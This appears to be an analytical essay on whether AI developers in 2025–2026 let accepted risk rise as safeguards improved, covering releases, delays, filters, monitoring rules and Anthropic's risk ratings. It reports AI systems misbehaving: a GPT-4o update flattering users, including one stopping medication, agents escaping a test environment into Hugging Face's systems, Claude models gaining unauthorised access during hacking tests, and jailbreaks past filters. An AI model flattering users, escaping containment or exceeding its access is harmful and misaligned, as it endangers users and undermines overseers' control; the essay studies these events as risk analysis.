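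This is the closest match to risk compensation in the sequence, since Anthropic made the model more capable and relaxed a rule at the same time, after working on its filters. It did keep some of the protection: in the public version, a weaker model still handled requests to build attacks or test a network's defences. Because the model was more capable, Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin, blocking more requests that were probably harmless to be sure of catching the dangerous ones.

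Better filters were one possible reason for the new permission, and progress by rival developers was another. In July, Anthropic had explained that it wanted to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models couldn't find, and that allowing it to find the rest was beneficial. Under this principle, Anthropic can permit more whenever its rivals' models improve, even if its own safeguards stay the same. Anthropic gave the example of Log4Shell, a notorious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover it would have been serious at the time but wouldn't matter now, because every scanner can detect it. This reasoning is sensible for a single flaw, but applying it to one release after another lets the standard loosen as other models become more capable, as the gradual-rise account predicts.

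Customers were also unhappy. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quoted Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests to AI models, as saying that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions.

Anthropic relaxed one safeguard before its replacement was ready. When it launched Fable 5, it required all conversations with models of this class to stay on record for 30 days, so that it could spot attacks spread over many requests. In September, it announced a system, due later in the autumn, that would let business customers store these records themselves. Until then, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 without keeping any records.

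### Improvements that nothing riskier followed

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it added automatic blocks against hacking, which Opus 4.6 had lacked. During training, it also experimented with ways to reduce the model's hacking abilities while improving its other skills. For that release, the company did not use the new blocks to offer the public a model as dangerous as Mythos Preview. But Anthropic said it would use what it learned to work towards a broad release of stronger models, and Fable 5 followed within two months. Over a window of two major releases, Opus 4.7 is therefore not an exception to the pattern of more capable systems following better safeguards.

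The biological filters on Mythos Preview are a better example. Anthropic had recently made them more robust and extended them to more subjects. It judged that the risk of a catastrophe from new biological weapons would remain low even if everyone could use the model, yet it kept the model restricted because of its hacking abilities. Better protection in biology did not lead Anthropic to accept more risk from hacking. If it had been aiming for a fixed total risk across all dangers, it could have made some trade of this kind.

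The change at the end of June is less informative because Anthropic was under strong pressure from the US government. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and US export controls had led Anthropic to suspend the model. Anthropic trained a new filter that stopped the technique in more than 99% of cases, then restored the same model with more harmless requests blocked than before. Safety improved while capability stayed the same. Two months later, Anthropic relaxed its hacking filters.

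Research biology is the most persuasive exception. Anthropic regards biology and medicine as the greatest opportunity for AI to do good and was eager to let scientists use its best models. By September, it had a much more precise biology filter and an even more capable model, but the public version of Fable 5.1 still passed life-science research questions to a weaker model. Anthropic offered the stronger model's abilities only through a programme for vetted professionals, which it had developed with the US government. A company with a fixed risk target might have done the same if its filter still couldn't separate medical research from work on weapons, but Anthropic kept the public restriction even though it had the model and the customers for it.

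## When safety falls short, do developers hold back?

If developers hold to a fixed level of acceptable risk, bad news about a model or a safeguard should make them hold back. Such cases can be better evidence than releases that follow a safety improvement, because developers want to release stronger models anyway, while a delay loses them customers and money, so they need some reason to accept it.

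A developer may hold back for reasons other than risk, such as a shortage of computing power, dissatisfaction with a model's quality or worry about its reputation. When it resumes also matters. A developer with a fixed target for risk would resume once it estimated that the risk had returned to that level, whereas one that mainly feared bad publicity would resume once people stopped complaining.

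### GPT-2 and GPT-4

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing news stories, but published only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two other researchers had published their own copy of the full model, so withholding the original did little to prevent misuse.

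Waiting nine months cost OpenAI little, because it had no products to sell at the time. The delay to GPT-4 was more expensive. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. It said it had spent more than six months making the model safer, with help from over 50 outside experts. That work also made GPT-4 more useful, so safety probably doesn't account for the whole delay.

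Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, didn't wait as long to release the model. In February 2023, it built an early version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine, and within days users were publishing long conversations full of insults and threats from the chatbot. Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions, then raised the limit in steps to 30 over the next few months. A company holding to a fixed level of acceptable risk would be expected to tighten limits after bad news and relax them as it dealt with the problem. But Microsoft may also have raised the limit because users disliked it, and it never said how much bad behaviour it was willing to accept.

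### A withdrawal and a delay in 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and praised bad ideas, including one user's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and finished in about a day.

Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, people in a small trial liked the new version, and OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. OpenAI launched the new version anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the numbers looked good.

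*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, by Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), describes how pressure to launch shifts the burden of proof onto people who urge caution, so that they have to show that something is unsafe. This fits the decision to launch the update, when OpenAI gave favourable statistics more weight than a vague doubt from experienced testers. The withdrawal was quick, but it was also easy, because OpenAI only had to restore the previous version. OpenAI acted after public complaints, as Redwood Research's analysis predicts of a developer that mainly responds to outside pressure, though by then it also had much stronger evidence of the problem.

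That summer, OpenAI delayed an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* reported that this was the second delay in four weeks, and that the company wanted more safety tests because it could not take the model back after release. The first delay, in June, had no obvious connection to safety. Sam Altman said only that his researchers had done something unexpected and impressive. The Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced a strong open model, Kimi K2, in the week of the second delay, so OpenAI may also have wanted time to improve its own model.

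Some evidence supports the safety explanation, though. Before releasing the model in August, OpenAI trained a version of it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user could achieve. Even this version did not reach the company's High threshold, and OpenAI found that it added little to what other open models could already do. The delay lasted less than four weeks and ended when OpenAI had evidence about the danger it had named. A developer with a fixed target would behave like this, since it should demand more evidence before a release it can't reverse, but so would a developer with a ceiling.

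### Shorter tests and late documents

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to test new models for serious dangers, compared with several months in the past. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous abilities had emerged only two months into testing. A year earlier, OpenAI had squeezed the tests of GPT-4o into about a week before a planned launch, according to the Washington Post. METR also said it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 model in April 2025.

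OpenAI replied that its tests had become more efficient. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that Johannes Heidecke, who was in charge of preparedness, credited automation with helping the company strike "a good balance". He had a point, because a computer can run in hours tests that used to take people weeks. But automated tests mostly find the problems that somebody designed them to find, and the GPT-4 tester was describing abilities that took time to discover.

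By then, OpenAI's models were also close to the High threshold in biology. As models approach a dangerous level, a developer with a fixed target needs better evidence before each release. It could still shorten its tests, but only if automation improved them enough to offset the added danger. OpenAI hasn't published enough to show whether automation did. The people who spoke to the Financial Times blamed competition for the shorter tests.

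Other developers released models before publishing the documents that describe their safety tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published the first model card for it, a short version of a system card, three weeks later. Google called the early release experimental and said it had already tested the model internally, but the public could use it. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking the promises it had made at the Seoul summit. OpenAI launched its Deep Research tool in February, about three weeks before publishing the system card. In April it released GPT-4.1 without one because, it said, the model wasn't a frontier model.

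xAI's case was the most serious. On 8 July 2025, the company had to stop its chatbot Grok from posting on the social network X after it produced a series of antisemitic messages. The next day, xAI launched a stronger model, Grok 4, with no published safety tests at all. A model card followed on 20 August. An adviser to the company said that it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities before the launch, and the offensive messages came from an earlier version. Still, a fresh and very public failure did not delay the next model even by a day.

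When a safety document is late, outsiders can't check the developer's judgement in the first weeks after a model's release, when people know least about the model. The delay doesn't mean the tests were late or poor. Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required large developers to publish a safety summary by the time they release a new frontier model, which gives them a strong reason to be on time.

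In the first public dispute under the law, in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with High hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and conceded that its wording had been ambiguous. Vague limits are hard to enforce because a developer can sincerely believe it is keeping to them, as OpenAI could have when it released this model.

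### Why Anthropic didn't release Model 2

In its Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic described an internal model, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and said it had no current plans to release the model. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents, gives increased concern about misalignment and cybersecurity as the reason. If that were right, Model 2 would be strong evidence of restraint, because Anthropic would have withheld a finished, stronger model from its customers on safety grounds.

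Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports a more ordinary explanation from Anthropic, which said Model 2 was one of "many different exploratory versions of models" that it trains but doesn't intend to release. The same Risk Report mentions another such model, Model 1, which was not much better than Anthropic's existing models. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic didn't expect to deploy Model 1 widely either.

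Anthropic's next release also makes the safety explanation unlikely. About two weeks after the Risk Report, the company released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, its strongest models yet at hacking. If Anthropic had thought Model 2 too dangerous because of hacking, it would probably have hesitated to release these models too, unless they were much better behaved.

Cost may have played a part. Anthropic had been unsure in June whether it had enough computing power to serve Fable 5, and Model 2 was only a modest improvement, so a separate release might not have been worthwhile. But Anthropic didn't cite cost, and there is no direct evidence that it was a factor. The best explanation is that Model 2 was a research version the company never meant to sell.

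Keeping a model from the public removes only some of its risk, because an internal model can still sabotage the company's work or speed up AI research. Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 and Model 2 heavily for writing code, running agents and generating data, and the company was not slowing its development overall. Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in what models could do. Under a fixed risk target, greater uncertainty would normally call for more caution, but Anthropic continued to rely on the model.

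### What changed after the agent incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had left a test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic has disclosed similar but less severe incidents of its own.

OpenAI reacted by immediately suspending research in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the other projects one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer.

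OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in its next model, Astra. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public example of a frontier developer slowing down a model specifically because of cyber concerns, although OpenAI said from the start that it would eventually release Astra.

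The company also changed its permanent rules. It separated risky work more strictly from the internet and from its other systems, so that a single breach would not be enough for an agent to get out. Previously, it monitored mainly the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which adds roughly 20% to the computing power this work needs. Staff are expected to pause the work if the monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

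This last rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, whereas in the disasters Barkett and colleagues studied, it fell on those who wanted to stop. Their account predicts that an organisation will explain away a warning and carry on, but OpenAI did not do that here. Barkett and colleagues chose three cases that had ended in disaster, and they acknowledge that these show how standards slip but not how often this leads to disaster.

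OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place, but kept some smaller experiments on hold. Four days later, it announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. At first, only a small group of testers would have access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regarded sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, so it was limiting a product it was keen to sell.

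The pause is strong evidence that risk constrained OpenAI that summer. OpenAI said the security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The pause is much weaker evidence that OpenAI holds to a fixed level of acceptable risk, because the company published the conditions for restarting the run but no estimate of the risk before or afterwards. Its safeguards were stricter than before the incident, but the model was also more dangerous, and nobody outside the company can tell which change was larger.

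Part of the remedy was also fairly easy. OpenAI found in later tests that the safeguards already on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. It had protected its research less carefully than its products, and could correct this in weeks without giving up any planned model.

In the August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, those that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". It said the incidents had made it less certain. It then released Fable 5.1 at the higher risk level. If "very low" had been its target, it should have delayed the release until its estimate returned to that level. The release is consistent with a ceiling somewhere above "low", or with a judgement that the benefits justified the extra risk.

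Two months earlier, Anthropic had also been reluctant to suspend Fable 5 over a flaw in its safeguards, and did so only when US export controls forced it to. According to *AI #173*, a weekly commentary on the industry, US officials telephoned Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and he tried to explain why he saw no need to shut the model down. Amodei may have been right that the flaw was minor, in which case even a developer with a fixed limit on risk would have left the model online.

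### The call to slow down

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face incident had shown how a group of agents could act against people's wishes. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group could take over much of the internet. In 2023, he had seen little point in slowing down, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Now he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

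Anthropic committed to only one of Dario Amodei's three proposals, which was to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The other two required agreement, first among companies in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (Choe, 2026) that Altman quickly promised OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and that Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, partly because of the safety work ahead.

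Staff had been pressuring both companies. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both, resigned earlier that week and accused them of "gambling with our lives". Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team the day before the essay appeared, and described colleagues who felt their companies were trapped in a race.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell its shares. He doubted that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would tend to protect the leader's position, so Anthropic's support for one is weak evidence of how much risk it accepts. Slowing down without its competitors would be better evidence.

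For eleven weeks, there was little sign that development had slowed. Anthropic began working with the evaluators and published figures on how much of its research AI was doing, how well it supervised its agents and how it used its computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the company would expect these figures to change if developers coordinated on a slower pace, which suggests that Anthropic had not changed its pace much on its own. It released Fable 5.2 in November, about ten weeks after Fable 5.1. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and was on GPT-6.2 Astra by late November. These releases are only a rough guide to the pace of development, because work on some of the models must have begun before the essay.

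On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. He considered six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

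This is the clearest case of Anthropic slowing down without pressure from a regulator or an embarrassing failure. The slowdown wasn't a complete halt. Charts Anthropic published on 4 December include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the charts, notes that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, so Anthropic already had a stronger model when it announced the delay to the next one. Investors didn't seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026).

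Amodei also introduced a 14-day waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it during that time for research on making future models more capable. He proposed that a future law require 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own period could become longer over time.

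In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the promised 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes for the sake of argument that rapid self-improvement would run through six more generations of Claude. Waiting 14 days each time would then add at most 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days under the proposed law. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers can continue with the previous model while they wait. Amodei described the waiting period as an experiment and a small first step.

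Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected to the wider strategy. Amodei had conceded that Anthropic's lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks the harm from this outweighs the benefit, because the safety practices that rivals would copy are still far from adequate.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a more systematic form of restraint in November. Companies would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and would not cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Anthropic's chief science officer welcomed the idea of shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later and teaches models skills such as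 writing code. A company could therefore make a model more dangerous without crossing a limit based on loss alone.

Pachocki's rule would formalize risk compensation by letting developers move to the next level of capability whenever monitoring improved enough. Whether the risk rose, fell or stayed the same would depend on how much monitoring had to improve before each step.

### Comparing the developers

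In 2022, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI made different choices about similar dangers, which they would not have done if they shared a fixed level of acceptable risk. Each had a capable chatbot that year. Google kept its chatbot mostly inside the company, partly because it feared that wrong or offensive answers would damage its reputation. Anthropic had a working version of Claude by the summer but did not release it, and later said this was to do more safety research and avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November.

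The differences disappeared within months. In January 2023, the New York Times reported on an internal Google presentation about how the company might "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. On 14 March, OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic began to offer Claude to businesses. A week later, Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public. ChatGPT's success explains why Google and Anthropic changed course, while no advance in safeguards that winter seems large enough to explain it. Google's presentation comes close to an explicit decision to accept more risk because a rival had.

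The companies also behaved similarly in the spring of 2025, when OpenAI shortened its tests and Google published a model card late, within weeks of each other. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both moved towards restraint at around the same time, though their moves did not match exactly.

| 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| April to June | No comparable restriction on a whole model | Restricts Mythos Preview, then releases Fable 5 with stronger safeguards |
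| July and August | Suspends some research; holds back its largest run until 28 August | Raises its estimate of misalignment risk; does not slow development overall |
| September | Releases Astra with limits on hacking; promises to admit outside evaluators | Releases Fable 5.1; calls for a slowdown; promises to admit outside evaluators |
| November | Proposes common limits on capability | Releases Fable 5.2; delays its next model; adopts a 14-day wait |

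OpenAI had more to fix because its incident was more severe than Anthropic's, which explains some of the differences. The shared timing doesn't prove that the companies were copying each other, because both were reacting to the same incident and the same rapid progress in hacking. But Altman's promise to admit evaluators came on the same day as Amodei's, which looks more like a response to a rival than the result of a separate assessment of the danger.

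When one developer holds back, its rivals can also keep going. While OpenAI was holding back Astra, an AI analyst told Axios that Anthropic would most likely reach human-level AI first if it alone continued. If OpenAI's leaders thought the same, each extra week of delay would have become harder to justify.

Changes within a single company are harder to explain by a fixed risk target than differences between companies. OpenAI spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer, reportedly cut its tests to days when its models were more dangerous, and then stopped major research for weeks after an incident. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April though no rule required it to, carried on in August though its own estimate of the risk had risen, and delayed a model in November though, by its own account, nothing had gone wrong. Either company could have kept to a steady level of risk only if the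 danger had changed in step with its decisions. The risk they accepted more likely varied with what they stood to lose by waiting, pressure from staff and the public, and what their rivals were doing.

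## Has the remaining risk, as far as it is measured, stayed level?

If developers hold to a fixed level of risk, the risk that remains after safeguards should stay roughly constant as models become more capable and safeguards improve. Models have become more capable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures software tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the longest tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate. This length was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

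Residual risk is much harder to measure. The nearest thing to a record of it is the series of ratings, such as "low" and "very low", that Anthropic gives its own risk. Other organisations measure parts of it, such as how long expert attackers take to get past a model's filters or how many incidents become public.

### Anthropic's ratings in February and August 2026

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's activities as a whole, including models that only its staff use. It suits the question better than a system card for a single model, because Wilde's theory is about total risk. For each threat, Anthropic assesses both the marginal risk from its systems and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices.

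The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the period up to 15 July. It focuses on Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2, while the February edition focused on Claude Opus 4.6.

| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models (in August, "misalignment in high-stakes settings") | Very low but not negligible | Low | Models had broken into real systems during hacking tests, which made Anthropic less certain |
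| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence | AI had sped up Anthropic's research, and its clearest tests no longer registered improvements |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible; corrected in August to low | Low but not negligible | Some conversations had bypassed the filters |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low but not negligible | No clear change |

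Three of the four ratings rose by a step within six months, and none fell. At face value, this fits a gradual rise in accepted risk much better than a fixed target, but the ratings rose partly because the danger grew and partly because the company discovered that the danger had been greater all along.

Anthropic judged in both February and August that it should continue developing and deploying AI, although its risk ratings were higher in August. In February, it wrote that this work passed "a societal cost-benefit test", since the risks were low and the work kept the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things. In August, according to Mowshowitz, it acknowledged that its work speeds up AI development elsewhere, because other companies train on Claude's outputs, use Claude in their own research and attract investment by pointing to what is possible. It also listed benefits such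 as Project Glasswing, its safety research and its support for some legislation.

This is the reasoning of a developer that weighs risk against benefit, as Anthropic's policy says it will. But Anthropic didn't say how much weight it gave the costs and benefits, or what level of risk would have changed its decision. Without this information, an outsider can't easily tell whether Anthropic weighed the risk carefully or would have made the same decision whatever the risk.

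### The filters that were not running

February's weapons rating was corrected because Anthropic's biological filters had not run for eleven months on conversations from contractors paid to give feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging, so nobody could review these conversations without the raw transcripts. Outside firms had vetted the contractors, but many of those firms had no screening that would have stopped someone who wanted to make a known weapon.

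Anthropic later used one of its models to review everything these people had written, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the lapse was very unlikely to have increased the actual risk.

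It nevertheless changed the February rating from "very low" to "low", because the original assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". In a separate breach, a few contractors gained access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, their access included Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

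With the correction, the rating for known weapons is "low" in both February and August, so the measured risk now looks level. This is weak support for a fixed target, because a developer can only aim at the risk it thinks it is running. In February, Anthropic thought this risk was very low. If very low risk had been its target, it should have become more cautious when it discovered the mistake, until its estimate was very low again. It closed the gap in April, but its estimate for July was still "low", and by then it had released a much more capable model to the public.

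The rating for new weapons is a better candidate for a measure of risk that stayed level. In February, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups to produce a new chemical or biological weapon. By August, The Next Web reports, Anthropic thought its models might give such groups significant help. Over the same period, it extended its filters to most of biology and chemistry. The rating stayed at "low" while the models became more dangerous and the safeguards became stronger, as risk homeostasis predicts.

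But a developer with a ceiling would also have strengthened its filters, to keep a more dangerous model below the limit. Anthropic also changed its threshold for this threat between the two editions, from AI that could "significantly help" such groups to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says its models do not meet the new threshold, but they might have met the old one. A reader who followed only whether the models had crossed the threshold would have seen no change.

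### How wide is "low"?

For new weapons, Anthropic offered some numbers in August. It broke the danger into three steps, and Mowshowitz gives its estimates. Each group capable of a serious attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of making one. Each attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of producing something much worse than COVID-19. If an attempt succeeds, there is a 5% to 20% chance per decade that somebody uses the weapon or releases it by accident. Multiplying the lowest and the highest figures gives

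*0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 1 in 200,000*

*0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1 in 500*

for each group. With ten such groups, the range would be about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the range of estimates Mowshowitz attributes to Anthropic.

The top of this range is 400 times the bottom, so the risk could rise a hundredfold, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 200, and still be within it. Mowshowitz thinks several of the figures are too low, and objects that the chance of success should depend on how much help AI provides. It is also unclear how much of the danger Anthropic attributes to its own models. Still, the estimate shows that a constant rating of "low" is weak evidence that the risk has stayed level.

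Anthropic has not strictly defined the difference between "very low", "low" and "medium" risk, as Mowshowitz points out. On a scale with only three levels, the rating would usually stay the same whether or not a developer was working to keep the risk constant.

### The misalignment series

Anthropic has rated the risk from misaligned models four times, which makes this its longest series.

| Date | Main models | Anthropic's rating |
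|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the October assessment as practice for future obligations under Anthropic's policy. The rating hardly changed between October and February. In April, the risk had risen by less than a full step, so Anthropic had to qualify its rating, and in August the rating rose again. Over the same ten months, the models became much more capable and Anthropic's internal monitoring became more extensive. If Anthropic had a fixed target for this risk, it let its own estimate rise above that target.

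Anthropic's explanation for the August change complicates this. It wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but that it chose the higher rating because recent incidents had made it less certain. Senior staff disagreed about the decision. Their disagreement became public because Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to compare a draft of the assessment with internal documents, then published the model's review. The review called the draft largely faithful, but described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and criticized Anthropic's redaction of an especially informative incident. Mythos 5 is Anthropic's own model, so the review wasn't independent, but the model had access to material that outsiders didn't.

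Mowshowitz makes a strong argument that "very low" was never a justified rating for the total risk. The total includes the risk that somebody deliberately trains a model to misbehave, which Anthropic rated "low", and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. Mowshowitz is inclined to call the total "medium".

The method behind the rating also changed. In February, Anthropic based its argument partly on what Opus 4.6 could not do, including its limited ability to carry out long software tasks. That kind of reassurance disappears as models improve. For August, Anthropic devised a more formal argument, which the post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains. It divides misalignment into three kinds: the kind Anthropic already knows about, an unknown kind that affects a model's behaviour almost everywhere, and an unknown kind that appears only in particular situations. For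 each kind,

*risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents*

Anthropic then argues that most of these factors are low. For example, the chance of the known kind is high, since Anthropic has already seen it, but the company expects little catastrophic harm from it and thinks the company itself would probably prevent most of that harm.

The formula is sensible, but its factors are given in words, which can't be multiplied. Suppose "low" means anything from 1% to 10%. The product of two low factors could then be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%, and the uncertainty grows with each further factor. The factors also aren't independent. Much of the argument relies on Anthropic's claim that its models can't hide misbehaviour well. According to the post, Anthropic treats "absence of evidence" as "evidence of absence". If the claim is wrong, several of the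 low factors would be wrong too.

When Anthropic rated Opus 4.6's sabotage risk "very low" in February 2026, it did not know about an incident the month before involving an early version of the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes this incident and three others in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests that an outside partner had mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic discovered the January case in August. Had it known in February, the series might have started higher and risen less.

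### What METR accepted and what it didn't

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since the first one, and has mostly agreed with the ratings while criticising the arguments for them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, with one main disagreement. In March 2026, METR (2026) also agreed with the rating for Opus 4.6, but thought there might be similar problems that Anthropic hadn't detected. The discovery of the January incident suggests this concern was reasonable.

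In May 2026, METR reviewed the February section on automated research. Anthropic had rated the risk "very low", relying heavily on a survey of its own staff about how they used Opus 4.6. METR found that the survey had too few participants and its questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR added that the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

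METR wrote that it would "likely disagree" with the rating if it had only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the rating because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a whole field of research. The rating was probably right, but Anthropic had not shown this when it published the rating. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also covers revisions that METR expected Anthropic to make.

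By its November review, METR had much better access, including a private version of the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, even though it thought the models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold for AI-driven research. However, it said much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted could be read in several ways, and that both METR and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain about how to combine it.

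The two versions of the August report, compared in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), also differed in confidence. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". An error of that size hardly matters for a three-level rating, but it matters a great deal if the public uses such statements to check whether risk is steady.

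METR gave less scrutiny to the rating that changed most visibly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing from it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of a Risk Report but had not done so for the August one.

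### Tests that models have outgrown

When a model passes every test, the results establish only a lower limit on its abilities. METR (2026) ran into this problem before the release of Mythos 5. It tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks but couldn't establish an upper limit. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success, and partly because of information from Anthropic.

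While tests still work, a company can rate a risk very low because its model fails them. Once the model passes, the company has to rely on staff surveys, interviews and judgement. The rating may then rise even if the danger hasn't, because the company can no longer rule it out. Or the rating may stay the same because no remaining test can show an increase. Anthropic's ratings for automated research and misalignment both rose partly because the company could no longer rule out the danger.

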